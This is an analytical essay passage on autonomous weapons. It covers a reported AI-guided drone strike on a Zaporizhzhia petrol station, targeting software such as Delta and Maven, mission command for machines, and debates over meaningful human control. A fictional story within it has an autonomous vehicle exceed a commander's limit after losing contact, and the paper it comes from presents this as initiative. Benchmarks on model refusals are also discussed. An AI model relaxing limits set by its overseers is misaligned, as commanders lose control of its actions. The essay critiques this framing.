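The petrol-station strike, the best-documented case, involved a cheaper drone. The Molniya is a small plywood and foam aircraft that costs about $300, flies up to 30 kilometres and reaches 80 kilometres an hour, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Nga triển khai UAV nhựa xốp dùng AI*. A pilot ordinarily controls it, but Ukraine says that Russia has been testing a version that needs no pilot around Zaporizhzhia, a city near the front, since May 2026.

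The strike came after several weeks of warnings. Ukrainian units shot down some of the new drones in late June. They told sUAS News (*Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time*, 2026) that the drones were hard to detect and that Russian crews typically launched up to ten of them. On 3 July, Zakharchenko (*AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, 2026) reported that Russia had begun using them on a large scale. RegioNews' *Росіяни вдарили по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) reports earlier drone strikes on petrol stations in the city, on 23 and 24 June, but does not identify the type of drone.

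On 6 July a drone dived toward a petrol station, hit the wall of a building next door and exploded, according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an account of the Times investigation in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

The Times published its findings on 24 August, drawing on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and investigators who had examined wreckage from this attack and others. In their reconstruction, operators programmed a course to the station, and the software then searched the camera image for the kinds of object people had trained it to recognise, probably the propane tanks.

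Meduza sets out the evidence for this. The drones had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could have controlled them. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. In the wreckage, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Their contents were unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could examine the stored terrain images and the code. The specialists said the code revealed the kinds of target the drone was trained to attack.

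A missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but weak evidence about who chose the target. As Rzeczpospolita notes, a drone without an antenna could be flying to coordinates that a person had entered. The stored terrain images are also weak evidence about who chose the target, since they help the drone find its way. Only the code bears directly on the choice of target. Ukrainian officials and experts have described its contents publicly, but no independent group has published an analysis of it.

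It's also unclear how much of this evidence comes from the drone that killed people. Ukrainian officials told the Times that the unencrypted computer was from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but the wreckage they showed its reporters came from two other drones that had failed to explode. The article contains no picture of the fatal one. Nvidia confirmed the photographed module was its product and said it doesn't sell the module in Russia. This confirms the hardware, but the Ukrainian account is the only source for how the software behaved.

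The drone missed, so the point of impact is weak evidence of what it was aiming at. Investigators inferred that the propane tanks were the target from what the code could recognise and where the drone was heading. A drone aimed at a fuel pump or a fixed point on a map might have hit the same wall.

Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings about 6 July hold up, this would be the first documented case of civilians dying in a Russian attack with such a system. Russia has given no public account of the strike. Its defence ministry had not commented on the earlier reports about the drones either, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh.

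Even if the Ukrainian account is correct in every detail, the machine's share of the decision was small. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports analysts' worry that such drones leave machines to interpret the laws of war. But people had decided to attack a petrol station in a city and had judged propane tanks worth hitting. The software compared shapes in a picture with those from its training. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at Kharkiv's aviation institute, described it to the Times as a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track particular objects.

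The published accounts don't establish how much the drone decided for itself. If the station had only one group of tanks, the people who chose the station and the class of object had in effect chosen the target, and the software mainly improved the aim. If the drone would have attacked any matching object it passed on the way, it had real discretion over what to attack in part of the city.

Zaporizhzhia lies a dozen or more kilometres from the front, so at an ordinary Molniya's top speed the flight took at least nine minutes, long enough for customers to come and go at a petrol station. The drone had no antenna, so even if the operators had checked who was there before launch, they could not check again during the flight. That is true whatever the code did, and would have been true even if the operators had picked the exact tank themselves.

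### Software above the weapon

A Molniya's computer works with one camera and one warhead. Orchestration software, which operates above the level of the individual weapon, draws on hundreds of sensors and could in principle direct thousands of weapons. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS calls these the two levels of autonomy and argues that orchestration will matter more.

Ukraine's version is Delta. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and it grew as units asked for more. It now combines reports from drones, commercial satellites, microphones, electronic sensors, allied intelligence and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. It also helps units tell friendly drones from hostile ones, keeps drones out of each other's way, and uses software to analyze live video. Ukraine needs such a system because it flies about 400 types of drone and uses hundreds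 of thousands of drones a month.

The American Secretary of the Army told senators that Delta connects "every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform" in a single network. Delta shows crews what is out there and whose drone is where, but people still carry out the strike and decide whether to fire. CSIS describes a typical strike mission, Ukrainian or Russian, as needing a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer for the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to engage. Hitting one target with one small drone takes three to six people.

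The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to develop software that could find objects in drone video. The current system combines many kinds of intelligence on a shared map, marks possible targets, and helps staff send the ones they select to a unit that can strike. In March 2026 the Deputy Secretary of Defense made it a formal programme and, in effect, the core of the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services.

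Maven does less than its status suggests. CSIS found that it was designed for intelligence and targeting, and that it does not plan missions, keep aircraft apart or direct large numbers of drones in real time. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps are each building a system on top of Maven or alongside it.

Delta and Maven are decision-support systems, but they narrow what people consider. An officer may never see an object that the software fails to mark, even one the officer would have recognised, and a wrongly marked object is presented as if it had been correctly identified. Whether the officer checks it properly is a matter of supervision, but the software has influenced the choice before any check takes place.

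Today people connect the two levels. Delta provides a picture of the wider battle but does not choose targets. The V2U may choose a target, but it does so without that picture. If software passed tasks directly from one level to the other, a single order could send many weapons against targets that nobody had looked at. Aegis does something close to this in its most automatic setting, but only for one ship and against objects in the sky.

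### Has anyone fielded complete autonomy?

*Defining Autonomy* judged in mid-2026 that no weapon could yet take a goal from people and then plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike. It judged that Russia had come closest with the V2U.

The same paper later warns that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The other CSIS study judges that Russia has probably fielded one such system, but describes the overall result as functional independence at the front rather than comprehensive autonomy. These statements are consistent only if "fully autonomous" sometimes means that a machine does everything and sometimes just that it picks the target without an operator.

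Under the demanding meaning, the AI-equipped Molniya, as Ukrainian investigators describe it, meets two of the requirements because it navigates by terrain images and identifies its target. But people programmed its course, and with one warhead it has hardly any choice in how to strike. The V2U may do a little more, if reports of groups coordinating in flight are accurate. The July strike therefore doesn't overturn the CSIS judgement, and neither does any later evidence.

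That judgement is much less reassuring under the functional definition that governments use, because a drone can fall well short of complete autonomy and still pick what it attacks. Harpy met that definition decades ago.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argues that drones with machine learning still need people to identify a target or to retrain the software for unfamiliar surroundings, and that most need some communication with an operator. If the Ukrainian account of the Molniya is right, at least one drone can now identify targets without a person and operate without communication, but the need for retraining remains. A drone that has learned to recognise propane tanks cannot work out that a fuel lorry would serve its commander's purpose just as well.

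Bondar's statements reflect how quickly the evidence has changed. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, she said that "killer robots" were not yet on the Ukrainian battlefield. By August 2026 she was calling the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Most of what is known still concerns experiments. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, placed autonomous target selection in the early stages of combat testing on both sides. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukraine's forces were testing such systems in occupied Crimea, and nobody has reported deaths from those attacks.

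### Routine, tested and promised

Machines routinely choose individual targets where the target profile is simple and civilians rarely match it, as with air-defence radars or missiles closing on a ship. They also routinely guide weapons to targets people have picked, and sort and display intelligence for people who then decide. Navies, drone crews and headquarters staffs rely on these functions, and the accounts of how they work don't depend on a single source with a stake in the matter.

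Choosing targets on land, among objects that civilians also own, is a different category. There is substantial evidence that Russia has tried this in combat, but almost all of it comes from Ukraine, and how well the software tells objects apart is unknown. Manufacturers' claims are even weaker evidence. In *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a single battlefield test about two years earlier. His account is unconfirmed, and he has a commercial interest in it because he sells drones.

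Planners expect software that can run a whole force, from detecting targets to assigning weapons and firing them, but it is not yet in use. CSIS thinks it will "soon" select and engage targets without an operator. The Pentagon has requested roughly $54 billion for 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which started in late 2025 with $225 million. The request shows how seriously the Pentagon takes the idea, but it is not evidence that the software will work.

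## Can a machine be commanded the way a human subordinate is?

Orders given to software of this kind have to still make sense after the situation has changed and the radio has failed. Armies have long had the same problem with people, and many deal with it through mission command, in which superiors state the result they want and subordinates decide how to reach it. Some military writers want to command machines in the same way, while others think this overlooks much of what a subordinate does.

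### "What, not how"

Mission command, which Germans call *Auftragstaktik* (mission-type tactics), goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, wrote that no plan extends with any certainty past the first encounter with the enemy's main force. An order that prescribes every step therefore tends to fail just when the person carrying it out most needs guidance. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command: Advance Control Directives* (2023) gives the example of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British attackers to disaster.

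NATO has since adopted mission command as its overall philosophy of command, though Hepworth and colleagues note that Western armies differ considerably in how they practise it.

Suppose a lieutenant receives the bridge order. The mission order states the result, that no armour may cross for twelve hours. The commander's intent adds the purpose, to give reinforcements time to reach the near bank. The commander also says how much risk is acceptable, perhaps that the lieutenant may lose two drones but not the bridge. The commander and the lieutenant need a shared understanding of the problem.

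Australian doctrine treats initiative as a duty. If enemy tanks start boarding a ferry downstream, a lieutenant who knows the purpose of the order should do something about the ferry, or at least ask, even though it mentions only the bridge. The doctrine calls this initiative "disciplined" because it has to stay within the commander's intent. It also depends on trust. The commander trusts the lieutenant's judgement, and the lieutenant trusts the commander to support a sensible decision that turns out badly.

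### From control to command

One motive for extending mission command to machines is to keep soldiers from spending most of their attention operating robots. The U.S. Army's *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams* describes a programme to bring robots into the "intent, trust and understanding cycle" for this reason.

Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adds that mission command has been used in combat and keeps the commander as the final decision-maker. He treats trust as central and cites a survey of soldiers who direct air strikes. They considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more drone experience were more likely to prefer drones. The survey suggests that confidence in a machine can grow with use, but it doesn't establish whether the machine deserves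 that confidence.

Hepworth and colleagues make the fullest argument. They want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", because they think control defeats the purpose of autonomy. By control they mean that a person directly oversees a system and can intervene. This requires a working link, which an enemy can jam or trace, and it limits the machine to the speed at which a person can follow events. Armies don't supervise human subordinates this closely, yet they still hold commanders accountable for what those subordinates do.

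This is a good argument against continuous supervision, but it is weaker against limits that people set before activation, such as the ICRC's proposed restrictions on target type, area and duration. Those limits work without a radio link and take no time during the fight. Meaningful human command depends on them too, so part of this disagreement is about the word "control".

### Which principles carry over

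In 2020 Robert Bunker, a security researcher who taught at the US Army War College, asked whether each of seven principles of mission command could apply to a machine. Hepworth and colleagues reassessed six of them. In the table, "Partly" stands for Bunker's "Yes and No".

| Principle | What it requires | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Ability to do the task | Yes | Not reassessed |
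| Mutual trust | Confidence in each other, built on shared experience | No | No |
| Shared understanding | A common view of the problem, purpose and risks | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Acting on a stated purpose, method and end state | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Working from a result, without prescribed steps | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Independent action within the intent | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
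| Risk acceptance | Weighing risks and acting despite them | Yes | Yes |

Viher (2020), who reviewed Bunker's paper for a Croatian military journal, explains Bunker's reasons. Bunker thought competence and risk acceptance could apply to machines because software can calculate both. He rejected mutual trust because it is emotional and grows out of shared experience. He thought a machine could share a logical understanding of a mission but not a moral one. For intent, orders and initiative, he believed machines could manage problems with a clear mathematical definition but would do worse than people as the battlefield became more complex.

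Hepworth and colleagues agree that a commander can develop trust in a machine but the machine cannot return it. They change four of the other verdicts, citing recent advances in AI and their own review of the literature. In their view, a machine can hold a working model of the mission, its constraints and the commander's intent, and doesn't need a human's subjective understanding. Its software can then use the intent as objectives and limits when searching for a solution.

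Their revision is most convincing for mission orders, since planning software already works from a desired result. The change on shared understanding is harder to accept, because they reach "yes" partly by weakening the requirement. Bunker asked whether a machine could understand a mission morally as well as logically, whereas they ask whether a commander can rely on what it does. A plain "yes" is also premature because, as they acknowledge, researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, and nobody has defined the machine's part in it, let alone formalised or measured it.

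### The ambulance and the fallen tree

Hepworth and colleagues support their new verdicts with a fictional story. A munition hits an armoured vehicle, and a soldier nearby is badly wounded. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander decides to send the casualty to hospital in an autonomous ground vehicle and tells the vehicle aloud what it must achieve.

The vehicle's software proposes three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, the slowest is steep and well hidden, and the third runs partly under trees. The commander chooses the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure to detection rises above normal. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle then repeats back the mission and its main limits, as a soldier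 would.

On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, so it carries on and reports the change. Then it reaches a fallen tree, and the only workable detour adds 7 per cent, which is beyond the limit. It sends a message that doesn't get through, and takes the detour without an answer. The commander hears about the detour partway through and approves it, and the casualty reaches the surgeons.

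Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as disciplined initiative. The vehicle exceeded a limit to serve the purpose behind it, much as a good soldier might have. But the story doesn't show that the vehicle understood the purpose. A short rule would have produced the same journey: if the link fails and the casualty is stable, take the quickest detour that stays hidden. The story also can't show how often a real machine would choose well, because its authors chose the ending.

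When the vehicle loses its link, it gains authority to relax the commander's limits. This would be much more worrying in a weapon, because an enemy could jam the link to give it that authority. The US directive, by contrast, requires a weapon that cannot finish within its limits to break off or ask. Hepworth and colleagues offer their model for all military AI, including autonomous weapons, but nobody in the story uses the vehicle to attack anyone.

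The paper also warns of a danger in treating machines as teammates. In its example, a supply vehicle keeps following a platoon's sergeant. The soldiers might conclude that it has grown fond of the sergeant, when a quirk in its reward function makes it follow the most familiar beacon. A commander could similarly take a weapon's lucky result as evidence that it understands intent. Yet the paper also proposes giving robots the equivalent of a rank. This is meant to show what a robot is suited to do, but soldiers could easily take it as a sign of judgement.

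### Deciding in advance

Devitt used the phrase "meaningful human command" before Hepworth and colleagues did, but for a different arrangement. She wants commanders to do their thinking beforehand and record it in an "advance control directive", because people cannot think carefully at the speed of a cyber defence system or stay alert while an underwater drone does nothing for weeks.

The model is medicine's advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to say which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. In Devitt's version, a commander works through possible situations with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They use simulations that slow down fast systems, or speed up slow ones, until people can follow each decision. The commander then signs a document that authorises particular missions and actions. It describes the machine and the conditions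 it can handle, sets out the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and separates the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's. It also specifies what the machine must record for later review.

Once deployed, the machine compares what its sensors detect with the situations in the directive and carries out actions from the authorised set. Devitt expects such orders to be much more detailed than orders to people, because a human subordinate can interpret a loose order and complete the task. Hepworth and colleagues want the machine to do some of that interpreting. At the fallen tree, their vehicle uses the commander's intent to choose a detour that nobody approved. Under a directive, it could take the detour only if people had authorised that kind of action for when the link is lost.

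A directive gives people more say over what happens if they anticipated the situation. In medicine, Devitt reports a wealth of evidence that advance care directives don't lead to the outcomes that matter. Clinical conditions change quickly, and patients and doctors struggle to discuss enough of the possibilities. She warns militaries to take this seriously, but replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions and that it will not change its mind about the agreement. Restricting its functions helps in simple settings, such as a search for trapped miners. Its sticking to the agreement doesn't help when the problem is that the situation has changed.

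In medicine, a relative or doctor who reads a patient's directive can consider what the patient would have wanted, whereas software would have to match a commander's directive to events. Patients also decide mainly about their own bodies. Devitt recognises that commanders don't take the same physical risk, but answers that they still face moral injury and legal responsibility. However, the people most at risk from the weapon have no part in the agreement.

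### What a subordinate does besides obeying

Some objections to the analogy are about what machines lack. Bunker wrote that machines don't understand "honor, integrity or self-sacrifice", according to AUSA, the association that published his paper. In the abstract of *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (Small Wars Journal, 2020), he describes mission command as "solely meant for human-to-human" use. This describes how the doctrine began, but doesn't prove that it can't be extended to machines. The abstract also lists fear and hate among the things people feel and machines don't, and their absence might be an advantage to an army at a checkpoint.

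A more serious problem, which Payne raises in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (2015), is that commanders often learn what they want, and how much they will sacrifice for it, only as events unfold. A statement of intent written beforehand cannot contain a preference that its author doesn't yet have. Human subordinates who lose contact face this problem too, but they know their commander, the war and the politics around it, so they can often guess how the commander's priorities would change. A machine has only what people managed to specify and what it can infer from that. Payne also expects machines to find solutions that nobody anticipated.

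Payne doesn't want to ban autonomous weapons because he thinks adversaries wouldn't cooperate and machine speed will win battles. He concludes that these weapons will stretch mission command to its limit, because a commander's statement of intent may not cover everything they could do and the commander will have less chance to step in.

Annett and Giordano (2025) take a more restrictive view in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*. They argue that a person should evaluate and approve each target and engagement, because AI systems cannot yet accurately interpret intent or weigh consequences morally. They accept that this takes longer. They also claim that only human reasoning can assess whether the harm from an attack is proportionate, but they report no test of this.

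Many armies also expect soldiers to refuse a plainly unlawful order. Language models can do something similar in easy cases. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises an experiment in which eight models received 322 requests for help with violations such as targeting civilians, and most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests. The models are now old, and the requests were overt, without the ambiguity of real orders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) similarly argues that refusing explicit violations may be an insufficient measure because real conflicts contain grey zones.

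Refusal also needs to happen for the right reasons. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested newer models on 136 military scenarios, and all of them showed gaps in compliance with the law of war. Some refused scenarios in certain parts of the world, but none refused any set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence there was just as severe. A soldier whose refusals depended on the region in this way would be an unreliable safeguard. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), also a military benchmark, counts refusal as a failure. Refusals were rare, with one model declining 9 questions, or 1.7 per cent, but they tended to cluster in high-stakes questions, such as when force is authorised or how to treat detainees, where a refusal doesn't help a commander who needs a lawful answer.

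Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, consider what a better refusal would involve. The machine would have to assess a command before carrying it out and give reasons for refusing, and people would need a way to override some refusals. Their examples are civilian, such as a robot taxi that won't make an illegal turn. They would let a user overrule the taxi's legal objection by accepting liability, but not a refusal that protects other people nearby.

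This scheme doesn't fit weapons well. An order to fire on an ambulance is both illegal and dangerous to others, so one rule allows an override that the other forbids. A weapon also exists to endanger other people, so it cannot refuse every order that does so. And obeying an unlawful order remains unlawful for a soldier even if the commander accepts liability for it.

A soldier who carries out an unlawful order can go to prison. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) asks how anyone could deter or punish a machine, and warns that a weapon nobody can trace would be an ideal tool for crime. Engineers can correct the software after a violation, which may prevent a repeat more reliably than a prison sentence would, but then nobody is held responsible for the attack. Hepworth and colleagues reply that people always make the decisions that lead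 to deployment, so a chain of responsibility remains. This is a fair point, but with a human subordinate, the person who fires can also be held responsible and knows this beforehand.

### Wounded on the bridge

Suppose some enemy units are still on the near bank. Seven hours into the watch, they start sending their wounded back across the bridge in armoured vehicles. The order forbids any armoured vehicle to cross in either direction, but its purpose was to keep enemy armour off the near bank, and these vehicles are leaving. The law of war protects both wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting and vehicles assigned only to medical transport. An ordinary troop carrier with wounded soldiers inside is a harder legal case.

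A good lieutenant would probably notice the stretchers and which way the vehicles were heading, hold fire and call the commander. If the radio had failed, the lieutenant could let the vehicles leave and watch for their return, since a carrier might come back full of troops. But the stretchers might be invisible through a thermal camera at night, and a frightened or vengeful lieutenant might fire anyway. Critics of the analogy tend to compare machines with a subordinate who sees clearly and behaves well.

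Under the approach Hepworth and colleagues propose, the commander would have given the machine the purpose in some form. To apply it, the machine would first have to detect that the vehicles carried wounded, which a target profile based on length, engine heat and a turret cannot show. It would then have to infer that vehicles leaving the near bank don't threaten the reinforcements. If it failed at either step, it would have a valid target and an order to attack it.

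The ambulance story gives little guidance about what should happen next if the link is down, because relaxing a limit in that case helped a wounded soldier, whereas relaxing a limit on the use of force at the bridge could kill several people. Under a sensible design, losing contact could give the machine more discretion to hold fire but never more discretion to attack.

What an advance control directive covers depends largely on what people raise in the planning meeting. A lawyer would very likely raise marked ambulances, and somebody might suggest ignoring every vehicle that leaves the near bank. That rule would protect these wounded soldiers even if the machine could not recognise a wounded soldier. But if nobody thought of traffic in that direction, the closest match in the directive might be "armoured vehicle on the bridge".

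A commander could set the machine to hold fire in unfamiliar situations, but an enemy who noticed this could tie stretchers to its tanks and drive them toward the near bank. A lieutenant might also be fooled at first, but would probably become suspicious after a few tanks. The commander therefore has to decide whether it is worse for the machine to fire wrongly or to hold fire wrongly, seven hours before anyone knows what will be on the bridge.

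The comparison with a human subordinate holds for delegation within limits. A commander can give a machine a result to achieve, limits it may not exceed and conditions under which it must report, without directing every move. Software may even keep to a clear limit more consistently than a tired soldier, and it can do so without understanding why the limit exists.

Mission command relies on that understanding when following an order would no longer serve its purpose. The proposals assume that machines have it but don't show that they do. The limited evidence is discouraging. In the staff-planning benchmark, models did much worse when they had to infer an answer than when a document stated it. A fair test would give officers and machines the same intent and sensor feeds, then change the situation so that following the order no longer served its purpose. Researchers could count how often each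 rightly departed from the order and how often each wrongly did. Neither Hepworth and colleagues nor Devitt reports such a test.

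## At what point must meaningful human control be exercised?

Until somebody runs such a test, a commander cannot count on a machine to notice that the order it was given no longer makes sense. A person has to notice, or must have allowed for the possibility beforehand. Since 2013 people have argued over which of these is enough, mostly by disputing what "meaningful human control" requires. Some look for control at the start of each attack, while others look for it in the limits a commander sets, in the planning, or in the weapon's design.

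### Two premises and an open word

The phrase "meaningful human control" had appeared in an article on robotic warfare in 2001, but a British campaign group, Article 36, brought it into the debate. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) challenged the British government's promise that weapons would "always be under human control". In its own doctrine, the defence ministry considered a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system properly assessed what the law requires.

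Article 36 pointed out that people would set some parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon. If parameters alone counted as human control, the government's promise would not exclude any weapon. The group also asked that the people planning an attack know the surroundings, why each target was suggested and the weapon's likely effects. A person would have to start the attack by a positive act, and those people would have to answer for the result.

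Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, trace the demand for meaningful human control to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, doesn't have substantial control. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) had already used the similar example of someone pressing the button every time a light comes on to show that having a person "in the loop" does little to guarantee control.

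Together the premises imply that people need some control and that it must be more than nominal, but they don't establish how much is enough. Governments still have to define the threshold for "meaningful", and Article 36 (2016) accepts that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, think this "constructive ambiguity" helped the phrase spread among governments. It also let people drop the words "over individual attacks", which were in Article 36's original demand and gave the phrase most of its content. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found the phrase being used without those words, so it could also mean control over whole weapon systems or particular functions.

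The bridge order fits neither of the two cases that the premises exclude. A commander has chosen the place, the hours and the target profile, so the machine acts under some human control. Nobody presses anything after activation, so this isn't a case of a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them either.

### At each attack

Article 36 wants a human judgement for each attack, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) likewise rejects the idea that control over the whole operation can replace it. Neither position requires a decision before every shot, since one attack can include several targets. An officer who orders a salvo at six tanks in a column may be making a single attack. But after the weapon has attacked that column, it must not attack another until a person has considered the new target and its surroundings.

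Roff and Moyes place this judgement at the tactical level. A general who approved the campaign cannot make it, because the general doesn't know what is on the road. To judge an attack, a commander needs to understand its purpose, the weapon's behaviour and the surroundings in which the weapon will operate. Knowledge of the surroundings goes out of date fastest because people and vehicles come and go, though the commander's purpose may also change. Article 36 therefore argues that a larger area or a longer period always means less control when the surroundings are equally complex. A large stretch of open sea may still be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

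The weak point, as Roff and Moyes acknowledge, is that nobody has fixed the size of an attack. Suppose one enemy column reaches the bridge in the third hour and another in the ninth. If these are two attacks, the second needs a new human decision. If the whole twelve-hour watch is one attack, the commander's decision at the start covers both. Article 36 fears that militaries will adopt the second reading and stretch the definition of an "attack" as weapons become able to stay up for longer. It wants a rule on human control partly to prevent this. But then the two ideas depend on each other, because the rule requires people to control each attack, while the size of an attack is limited by what people can control.

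Critics also doubt that the standard adds much. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* notes that commanders already have a legal duty to gather information about a target and a weapon's effects. But a commander could gather excellent information at the start of the watch and still know nothing about conditions in the ninth hour. Article 36's standard mainly adds a requirement about how often someone must reassess the situation.

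According to a retrospective from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Moyes's earliest version of meaningful human control did not require physical control over the weapon. An operator who cannot call back a missile during a short flight may still have controlled the attack. Article 36's 2016 paper suggests that people may also need a way to intervene when a weapon operates for longer.

### Five levels of control

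Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher who belong to a campaign group of scientists and other scholars, think any single standard will fail, because one loose enough to permit Phalanx would be too loose for a weapon that hunts vehicles in a town. They adapt five levels of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and match each to particular uses.

| Level | Division of work | At the bridge | Where they might accept it |
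|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | A pilot finds a tank on camera and fires | By default |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | An officer picks one of four marked vehicles | By default |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | The system picks a vehicle and waits for a yes | Targets that people chose in planning, or places without civilians, such as the high seas |
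| L4 | Software selects and attacks, but a supervisor can stop it | The system fires unless an officer objects | Purely defensive weapons, such as Phalanx |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks within goals that people set beforehand | The commander switches the system on and leaves | Nowhere, unless the limits are extremely tight |

L1 and L2 apply unless governments have agreed internationally on an exception for a particular weapon and use. Each exception is an if-then rule. The "if" part covers the mission, the place and the way the weapon works, and the "then" part gives the level of control. One rule might be that if a weapon only shoots down incoming shells, in a place with few other objects, a supervisor with a veto is enough. Loitering, machine learning and swarming make a weapon harder to predict, so they count in favour of a higher level of control.

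The levels are based on three jobs that the authors think only a person can do. A person has to catch malfunctions before they kill civilians and be answerable if the weapon breaks the law. A moral agent, which a machine is not, also has to make the decisions about people's lives, including the lives of enemy soldiers. A lower level is acceptable only where a person can still do all three jobs.

Two cases show how Amoroso and Tamburrini separate L1 from L5. Some missiles coordinate in flight so that no two hit the same tank, and in a sense each picks its own target. They still put these missiles at L1 when an operator has ordered the destruction of a specific line of tanks. They call the British Brimstone missile a borderline case in the mode where it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator has drawn. It cannot loiter, so an operator would waste it unless there were targets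 in the box. But they wouldn't make an exception for it, because the missile chooses what to hit, not the operator.

They add that the original Brimstone, which had only this mode, was incompatible with British rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that lets a person select the target with a laser. They take this as evidence that even the weapon's users dispute whether such autonomy is acceptable. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because British forces in Afghanistan were fighting insurgents who lived among civilians and had hardly any armour. The same air force might write different rules for a war against tank divisions.

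The if-then rules avoid the problem of a single standard, but governments would have to agree on exceptions weapon by weapon when they have not yet agreed on a treaty. Until they settled those exceptions, the default would prohibit even Phalanx in automatic mode.

### Limits as a form of control

The ICRC's concern about autonomous weapons starts with the fact that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike (ICRC, 2021). *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, recommends three kinds of control that people can still exercise. As SIPRI summarises them, people can restrict the weapon itself (for example, its types of target), restrict the environment in which they use it, and supervise it.

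At the bridge, the commander could narrow the target profile to tracked vehicles with turrets, shorten the order, close the road to civilians, or post an officer with a stop switch. Some invented numbers show why these restrictions are a form of control.

Suppose 200 civilian lorries cross the bridge every day, spread evenly over day and night, and the classifier wrongly marks 0.5 per cent of them as armoured vehicles. If the system attacks everything it marks, the expected number of wrongful attacks is

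lorries per hour × hours × 0.005

A twelve-hour order exposes 100 lorries to the system, and the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.5. A two-hour order exposes about 17 lorries, which lowers the expected number to about 0.08. The last column below assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent.

| Length of order | Civilian lorries | Expected wrongful attacks | Chance of at least one |
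|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 1.4 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| Two hours | 17 | 0.08 | 8% |
| Twelve hours | 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Thirty days | 6,000 | 30 | Practically certain |

Cutting the order from twelve hours to two reduces the expected harm as much as cutting the classifier's error rate to a sixth. The commander can shorten the order in the field, without trusting anybody's test results. A shorter order also limits the harm if the error rate is higher than estimated. If the true rate at the bridge were 2.5 per cent instead of 0.5, the twelve-hour order would lead to 2.5 expected wrongful attacks and the two-hour order to about 0.4.

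The expected number of wrongful attacks also grows with the area covered, so it triples if the order covers three such bridges. Restricting the environment can reduce that number more than restricting time does. If a roadblock lets only ten lorries a day through, the twelve-hour order gives 0.025 expected wrongful attacks, fewer than the two-hour order on an open road.

These figures assume even traffic. If 60 lorries cross in two hours on market morning, an order covering those two hours gives 0.3 expected wrongful attacks, more than half the figure for the whole twelve hours. A time limit therefore gives more control to a commander who knows the road's traffic than to one who picks two hours because it seems cautious.

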